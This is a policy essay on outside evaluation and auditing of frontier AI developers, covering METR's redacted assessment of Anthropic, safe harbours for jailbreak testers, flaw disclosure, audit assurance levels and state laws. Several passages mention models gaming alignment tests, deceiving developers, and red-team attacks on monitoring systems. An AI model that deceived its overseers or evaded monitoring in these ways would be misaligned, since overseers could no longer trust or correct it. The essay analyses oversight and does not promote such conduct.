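The White House decided not to publish the framework, the test metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Axios learned that open-weight models would be exempt, but smaller companies and outside researchers could not check the criteria. Secrecy about the test questions is easy to defend, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them, but it is harder to defend secrecy about which models the framework covers and what happens after a bad result. Without that information, the public can't tell whether the middle or right-hand column of the table describes the framework.

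On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Its "four layers of controls and auditing" include checks by outside evaluators and independent supervision by the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start". It mentions possible future laws, so Sacks and Amodei could each find support for their view in it.

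Cooperation has won AI developers less goodwill than the political case might suggest. Anthropic had a testing agreement from 2024, yet in March 2026 the White House banned its models from military use after the company tried to restrict their use in surveillance and autonomous weapons. Soon afterwards the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October, lawmakers and White House officials saw the leaders of AI companies as a "monumental political liability".

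### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed making outside testing compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside developers, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of the most advanced AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government could also block training or a release.

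Amodei presents this as an extension of what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some people take jobs there because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. But a developer that ignores the pressure can carry on as before, and Amodei concludes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

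Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry controls its regulator for its own benefit, but Sacks applies it to rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. Audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", he wrote, particularly when a company sells a single family of models. He said the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer with $20 billion in revenue and 50% from one with $40 million.

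The strength of the objection depends on which companies the law covers. Amodei is proposing legislation for frontier AI, the most capable models, and a law limited to their developers would exempt most of the companies Sacks has in mind. Exempting small models is risky, however, because people can download some of them and remove the safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen point out.

People outside the Trump administration also suspect Anthropic's motives. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic can't afford to lose its place in an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing very fast. The companies wary of tighter rules have commercial interests too. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google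 and Meta feared that such rules would lock in the lead of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to New York Times reporting that Masnick quotes. Several of these companies make open-source models or sell hardware to businesses that use them, and their executives privately argued that such models were good for the country.

### Telling safety from advantage

A developer that wanted only safety would accept evaluators it couldn't choose and a regulator that could raise the standard later, even if this slowed its own releases more than its rivals'. If it wanted only a competitive advantage, it would prefer lenient evaluators and support rules that burdened its rivals more.

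Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, is the best available evidence on this point because it specifies who would have power over whom. Outside evaluators would have to assess developers for catastrophic risks, but the evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them, and would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI.

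Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation, though he thought its provisions on developers' security and on models that escape containment were better. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out ideas that were still too new. He promised to revise the part on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a company need not circulate its ideal bill, but considered this one unacceptable even as a compromise.

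The draft seems to count against the claim that Anthropic wants only safety, but it doesn't show that the company was seeking an advantage over rivals. Hashim attributes the weak provisions to self-protection by a company that the executive branch had already targeted. A developer in that position might want a court to check the Commerce Department's power over it, even if it cared a great deal about safety. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly supported giving the government power to block models.

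Some of Anthropic's other conduct is hard to explain as a pure search for advantage. It gave up military business rather than drop its limits, and it recently postponed releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But Amodei says responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers. His strategy is meant to make safe conduct profitable, and where it succeeds, a developer interested only in profit would behave in much the same way.

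The timing of developers' actions suggests that pre-empting regulation isn't their main motive. Federal regulation became less likely when the Trump administration began removing Biden-era AI rules in 2025, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still co-sponsored Gray Swan's public contest that spring. Concern for safety may explain this, but state legislatures were also still considering laws, and the contest gave sponsors attacks they could reuse. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) reported that several chief executives asked for regulation in September 2026, when Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. A developer trying to avoid a law would have had little reason to ask for one, but a developer that hoped to burden its rivals or was worried about its own models might have.

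According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. This makes an AI law more likely and gives developers more reason to influence its wording. If Anthropic's next draft let a regulator set standards for evaluators, that would be better evidence of its motives than another call for testing, because Anthropic would be giving up control over its own audits with no obvious gain over its competitors.

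## The sceptical case: developers control the test

Most outside testing is voluntary, so the developer can set the terms in advance. It can choose the tester, supply a particular version of the model, limit the questions, decide when the testing happens and reserve the right to cut material from the published results. Critics argue that this control lets a developer gain a reputation for openness at little risk, because it can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model whatever they found. It can advertise a good result, and it can respond to a bad one by narrowing the next test or publishing only a short summary.

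Even when an evaluator works carefully and reports the results accurately, the public can get too favourable an impression, because the developer decided which testing took place.

### Security theatre

In computer security, "security theatre" means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by Michael Feffer and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, made this criticism of AI red-teaming. It examined six exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the models at DEF CON 2023. Only three of the six led to published examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found, and only one led to a full public set of attacks, 38,961 in total. Testers with little time tended to return to whichever risk most easily produced harmful output, so risks that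 were harder to elicit may have gone untested.

"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" accepts that developers may use red-teaming effectively behind closed doors, but argues that presenting it as the answer to every risk verges on security theatre. After also reading public comments sent to NIST, the researchers concluded that talk of red-teaming did more to "assuage regulators" than to offer a concrete solution. They acknowledge that their six cases, found through news stories and public reports, can't show how common the problem is. Their more lasting contribution is a list of questions for organisers, such as which version of the model is being tested, who will see the findings, why any details are being withheld and who must fix the problems.

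Some campaigners against superintelligence object to outside evaluation altogether. They argue that, because experts disagree so widely about the danger, a developer should have to prove its research safe before continuing. Evaluators reverse this by letting the developer continue until somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators can't supply the proof of safety either. The UK AI Security Institute states that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to designate any system as safe.

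The public bears the burden of proving that an AI system is unsafe unless a law says otherwise, and getting rid of evaluators wouldn't change that. When American drug companies were first required, in 1962, to prove that a medicine worked before selling it, the regulator that would judge the proof already existed. A law requiring AI developers to prove safety would also need people able to judge the proof, and evaluators are gaining that experience now. This is a good answer to the complaint that evaluation is useless without a law, but a weaker one to the worry that legislators who see testing under way will feel less need to pass one.

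### Who tests, and who pays them

The best count of who does the testing comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study of 75 public system cards, the name many leading developers use for their model cards. It traced every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, an average of just over two per card.

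The same few outside evaluators appeared across several developers, and in some cases a developer funded an evaluator that was helping to assess it. The funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it could miss other financial ties. It also counts citations, so a quick benchmark run has the same weight as months of work. The small number of outside evaluators is more worrying than the high internal share, which isn't damning in itself because a developer ought to test its own product more than anyone else does.

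*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. Few developers build the most capable models, so an evaluator that falls out with one developer loses a good part of its access to those models, while the developer can ask another evaluator or do without one.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tried harder than most to stay financially independent. It relies mainly on donations, and takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. METR does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text developers use to charge for their models.

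In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that developers give METR millions of dollars' worth of free tokens, which are their main product. The tokens METR uses to test the donor's own model are part of the access any tester needs, but those it uses for its general research and engineering look more like a grant. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, but concedes that he can't prove the money was meant for METR. Personal ties may matter more. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

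METR has published findings unfavourable to Anthropic despite these ties. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator trying to protect Anthropic would probably have left out both findings. But readers can't tell whether METR left out other criticisms.

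### Which model, which questions and when

A developer can look better or worse depending on which version of a model it gives testers, as the mix of models at DEF CON 2023 showed. Readers can't correct for that unless they know which version was tested, and sometimes they don't know even when nobody is hiding it. The name GPT-5 covered several models, for example, and METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 did not make clear which one it had tested. Lucas Sato of METR later explained that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that the evaluation should have specified this.

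Developers have more control over the results when they limit a test's scope, because testers can't find flaws in what they never examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outside assessments mostly measure what a model can do and seldom cover the developer's security, platform controls or governance. Even a test of internal controls can be partial. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, but the work covered only some of them.

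The Frontier Model Forum defends flexibility, arguing that the right mix of outside assessment depends on how close a model is to a dangerous capability, how the developer will deploy it, what expertise the developer already has and which risks are of concern. This is partly sensible, since a small translation model does not need to be examined by a biosecurity specialist. But the developer makes all four judgements and has an interest in their outcome.

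The developer may also decide whether an outside test happens at all. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises outside evaluation of the dangerous capabilities it tracks only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this wording 25 per cent for having outsiders replicate the developer's evaluations. OpenAI sets its own release dates, and a tight one could make an outside test infeasible. In September 2026 the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. Its list of possible questions included whether companies should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

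A test just before release can also come too late. METR has argued since January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release, because the developer's own staff and agents are already using it. Publication adds more delay. METR's finding about the early warning threshold concerned the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, but it appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. Much of that was METR's own working time, so Anthropic isn't to blame for all of it, though it did decide when the work could begin.

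### What the public gets to read

That finding accompanied a larger project, the clearest recent example of a developer controlling publication. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it expected.

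METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and the report states that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

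Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. The public evidence includes an analysis of benchmark scores that put Anthropic's rate of improvement since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the rate has hardly changed, so a reader who accepts "about twice" has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Readers also have to trust METR's judgement for its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

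The public still learned something from the exercise that Anthropic had not disclosed. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's sentence was defensible but misleading, and only someone who had read the private version could have pointed that out.

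Anthropic defends the redactions by saying that the missing details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Hiding a working jailbreak or a method for making a weapon is easy to defend, because publishing it would hurt people who have no stake in the company, whereas hiding a trade secret protects the company. Anthropic's reason falls somewhere between the two. If faster AI development is as dangerous as Anthropic believes, helping rivals speed up would harm the public, but Anthropic would also lose its lead. Outsiders can't tell how much each consideration influenced the decision to redact.

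Developers could avoid this problem by showing the evidence in confidence to someone who isn't a competitor. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British committee, asked for the unredacted report on 27 November. Pip White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied that day that reasons for not publishing material are not reasons against showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic may fear a leak from Parliament, but White's letter doesn't mention one, and Byrne has the stronger argument so far.

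Many redactions are harmless. Sato listed the material cut from METR's GPT-5 evaluation, including details of a checklist and some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of it affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, contains a similar assurance, with exceptions marked in the text. These statements let readers tell which redactions matter, and without METR's right to make them, the November assessment would have looked much like the others.

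Developers can also shape the public record by choosing which results to feature. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that they do this through the access they grant and the findings they include in their system cards, and that "somewhat scary" results about a model's abilities can work to their advantage.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this kind of selection can matter. Suppose a sound model passes an outside test 90 per cent of the time and a flawed one 50 per cent of the time, and a buyer initially thinks the two are equally likely. If the developer commissions one test and must publish the result, a pass should raise the buyer's confidence that the model is sound to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 per cent.

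Now suppose the developer privately commissions three independent tests and publishes only a pass. A flawed model fails all three just one time in eight, so its developer can publish a pass 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for the developer of a sound model. A buyer who sees the pass should be only 53 per cent confident that the model is sound, even though the published test was conducted honestly. Announcing each test when it begins would prevent this, because buyers would notice the missing results.

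### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", and asked other frontier developers to do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

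On-site evaluation would remove some of the limits on scope. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluations have given no access to a developer's live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether its internal safeguards are good enough. Such on-site work is common in other industries, including nuclear power. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It set conditions for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the METR team has six people, with company hardware and desks, and Anthropic has no veto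 over publication of their risk analysis. However, the November assessment showed that a developer can remove most of the evidence for an evaluator's conclusions even when it cannot veto them.

Gyges rejects the comparison with banking. Bank supervisors work for the government, which can punish a bank that breaks the rules, whereas Anthropic can revoke any power METR has. He also points out that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The point about numbers is weaker, because inspectors can learn a lot from a sample, but he is right about authority. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but it can't stop a training run or insist on staying, and its staff know this when they decide how hard to push. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

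*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, raises a different problem, one that would remain even if METR were perfectly independent and ten times the size. Cotra thinks outside verification is valuable but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Financial auditors check standardised claims against settled rules. AI developers don't make standardised claims about risk, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that the model learned in training to game them. If evaluators issue a verdict based on private evidence, other researchers can't dispute their reasoning, and the field can't develop the standards it lacks.

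The practical reply is that evaluators with no legal right of access can test a developer's internal systems only if the developer invites them. Invited evaluators have found vulnerabilities that nobody could have found by using a public chatbot. METR found several new ones during the three weeks it spent attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found a number of vulnerabilities.

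### Levers a contract could remove

An evaluator with some bargaining power could take away a good deal of the developer's control by refusing to start without certain terms.

| Lever | Term the evaluator could require | What the developer would still control |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tester | A fixed period, with early dismissal only for listed reasons | Whom to approach, and whether to renew |
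| Model version | Written confirmation of the version and its safeguards; the right to retest the released product | Changes made after the retest |
| Scope | The evaluator picks the questions; the report lists every refused request | The refusals themselves |
| Timing | Agreed dates, a minimum number of weeks and a deadline for publication | Whether to release the model before the results arrive |
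| Publication | No approval needed for conclusions; cuts only in agreed categories; an unredacted copy for an agreed outside reader | Cuts within those categories |

Some developers have already accepted parts of this. In the November assessment, METR kept control of its conclusions, as the publication clause would require, and could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* used the same assessment window for all four developers, 16 February to 16 March 2026, which left each less room to pick a flattering month. Evaluators can also improve their reports without asking developers for many concessions. *Audit Cards* (2025), which examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, proposes that evaluators describe who they are, what they covered, their methods, their access, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the work.

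The biggest gap in METR's terms is that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Allowing fewer kinds of redaction would help, but showing the unredacted version to an agreed outside reader would probably help more, because the reader could check METR's reasoning while Anthropic kept its secrets from rivals. The UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models, would be an obvious candidate.

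Contracts would still leave developers free to choose their evaluators. If METR insists on strict terms, a developer can hire a less demanding evaluator and still announce that it has had an independent assessment. Evaluators could make this harder by publishing a common set of minimum terms, so that journalists and customers could ask why a particular assessment fell short of them. Guaranteeing access for a fixed period would also partly answer Gyges's complaint about revocable access, because Anthropic would have to break a contract to remove its evaluators early.

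## The case for legal duties and protection for testers

An evaluator's contract binds only the developers that choose to sign it. People who want legal rules think too few will sign, because a developer that skips an audit saves the fee and perhaps several weeks, while users and bystanders bear much of the harm if the model fails. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that customers can put little pressure on a developer that sells little to businesses or releases nothing, and gives Safe Superintelligence as an example.

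Commercial incentives also influence who gets to test and what they look for. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programme. Other applicants sometimes heard nothing back. Some researchers might also choose less controversial subjects, such as text instead of images, to avoid trouble with a developer. These observations come from informal discussions among people who already did such research, so they leave out anyone who gave up before starting.

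### A safe harbour for good-faith testers

Testers who try to jailbreak a closed model usually break the developer's terms of service, which forbid the outputs they are trying to produce. The developer can then close their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Each suspension cost him money, and the company's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

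A developer might also sue. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits against people who use a computer without the owner's authorisation or beyond its limits, and a developer could argue that a jailbreak goes beyond those limits. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how well either law applies to prompting a chatbot, but uncertainty alone can deter a graduate student. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

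Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises. In a legal safe harbour, the developer agrees not to sue good-faith testers, treats their work as authorised under computer-crime law, and waives any terms of service that forbid it. In a technical safe harbour, the developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, offers an appeal to anyone it suspends, and restores accounts it closed by mistake. Testers must keep to the systems the developer lists, report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days.

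In 2024 Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide, at their "final and sole discretion", whether a tester had acted in good faith, so either could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked. Longpre and colleagues consider removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. A tester could then justify the work in court if necessary.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The legal promise gives them little cover, since it protects only people who followed the rules, and a court can examine their conduct afterwards. The technical promise is riskier because if a developer leaves an account open while a stranger extracts instructions for a weapon, the developer can't take them back after a later review. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility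 for any misuse of their access keys. For dangerous subjects this seems better than relying on appeals, though it would exclude some capable people without an institution.

A developer also cannot protect testers from prosecution. In some places, deliberately generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. The US Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 against charging people for good-faith security research, but its definition of that research may not cover testing a chatbot for racial bias. AI researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201, and the Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in support of legal protection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that the next chance to change the exemptions was three years away.

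Developers have adopted only parts of the proposal. Several already had safe harbours in early 2024, but these mostly covered conventional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the scope remained somewhat unclear. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* was still urging developers to publish explicit permission to test and promise not to retaliate.

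### One flaw report, many developers

A protected tester still has to get the finding to everyone who needs it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports on. The simulation attack from Gray Swan's competition worked against nine models. Without such a system, someone who discovered it alone would have to find the right contact at each developer, or tell one and leave the others exposed.

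Under the proposal, the tester would write one report in a standard format, listing the models and versions, the prompts and outputs, the steps to reproduce the behaviour, the policy it violates, and estimates of how serious and how common the flaw is. The tester would then send the report to a coordinating centre, which would work out who else the flaw might affect. For the simulation attack, that would be the developers of all nine models and the downstream developers whose products use them.

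Each developer would try to reproduce the flaw on its own systems and decide what to repair. The centre would track their answers and agree a publication date with the tester, so that a developer couldn't keep the flaw secret by ignoring the report. After that date, researchers could study the flaw and customers could ask what their supplier had done about it. The tester would need a safe harbour from all nine developers, since any one of them could otherwise close the tester's account or threaten to sue.

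Software security has used coordinated disclosure for years, but parts of it are harder with AI. A software company can often remove a bug completely, while an AI developer may only be able to make a jailbreak less likely to work. Nine developers will also finish their fixes at different times. Waiting for the slowest would leave users of the other models without a public warning, but if the centre publishes earlier, attackers learn a method that still works on at least one model. Telling more people in advance also makes a leak more likely.

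No current US state law on AI safety testing comes close to this system. California and Illinois let members of the public report a "critical safety incident", but the term mostly covers events that have already killed or injured someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe, but it wouldn't cover an ordinary jailbreak.

### Independent audits and levels of assurance

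*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as a process in which outsiders use confidential information to check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. It recommends auditing the whole company as well as its best-known model. Otherwise an auditor might approve the public product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined, or approve a filter that the developer relaxes a week later.

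The auditor and developer would first agree on the scope and the level of assurance, which is how far readers can rely on the conclusion. The auditor would then collect evidence, let the developer correct factual errors, and write a report listing anything it could not examine. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors may. The board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

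| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks with one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Careless practice; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
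| 3, high | Several years, with full access to every model and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |

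The costs are loose estimates. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it described level 1 as already achievable, projected that level 2 would be ready by mid-year, and called level 4 infeasible at the time. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was closer to level 2 than level 1 in time and access, but METR was estimating the speed of research rather than checking safety claims against a standard.

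The proposal also needs someone to inspect the auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal, does this for the firms that audit public companies. An equivalent for AI could accredit auditors, repeat some of their work and revoke the accreditation of those that did poor work. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes ending direct payment by the audited company, because an auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient even if its fee doesn't depend on the result.

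### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), an unofficial copy of the text, these developers must publish a safety framework that describes their approach to using third parties to assess these risks. They must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved for each new model, though a developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used none.

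According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Legislators left the audits out of the final law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, argues that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state attorney general.

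New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law, including its definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, but they don't have to hire an auditor.

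Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes.

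The lead auditor must sign a report that describes the methods, any conflicts of interest, and any material failure to comply. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A first fine could therefore cost a developer no more than a level 2 audit, so bad publicity may be a stronger reason to comply.

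SB 315 has two other weak points. The auditor checks compliance only with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency, which doesn't include the duty to report incidents. The developer also sends state officials a redacted report, and may still make the permitted redactions if they ask for access. Another part of the Act excludes any unredacted copy officials have from public records, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, but the audit section gives them no clear right to it.

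### Federal bills

No federal law requires outside audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reported on 30 September 2026 that President Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. The previous day's voluntary White House accord has no announced means of enforcement. By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the EU's code of practice for its AI Act lists situations that require independent assessment.

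Democrats in Congress have offered proposals besides the FRONTIER Act. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and a framework from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee for addressing catastrophic risks. Even after Democrats take over Congress in January, Trump could veto anything they pass, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house.

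### Cost, box-ticking and too few auditors

David Sacks's complaint about fixed costs is weaker against the state laws than against a general audit requirement. A $1 million audit would cost any developer that Illinois covers at most 0.2 per cent of its revenue. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's duties don't apply to companies that only use or build on other developers' models. However, California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require another law.

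Box-ticking is a more serious problem. Illinois requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer with a vague framework could pass every audit without making its models safer. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but *Frontier AI Auditing* found no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. It warns that companies will aim for whatever an audit measures, and that standards usually take years to revise while models change within months. It recommends that the law set the goals and let auditors choose the methods, including loosely structured red-teaming. Auditors with that much freedom need close supervision, because developers will otherwise look for the most agreeable auditor.

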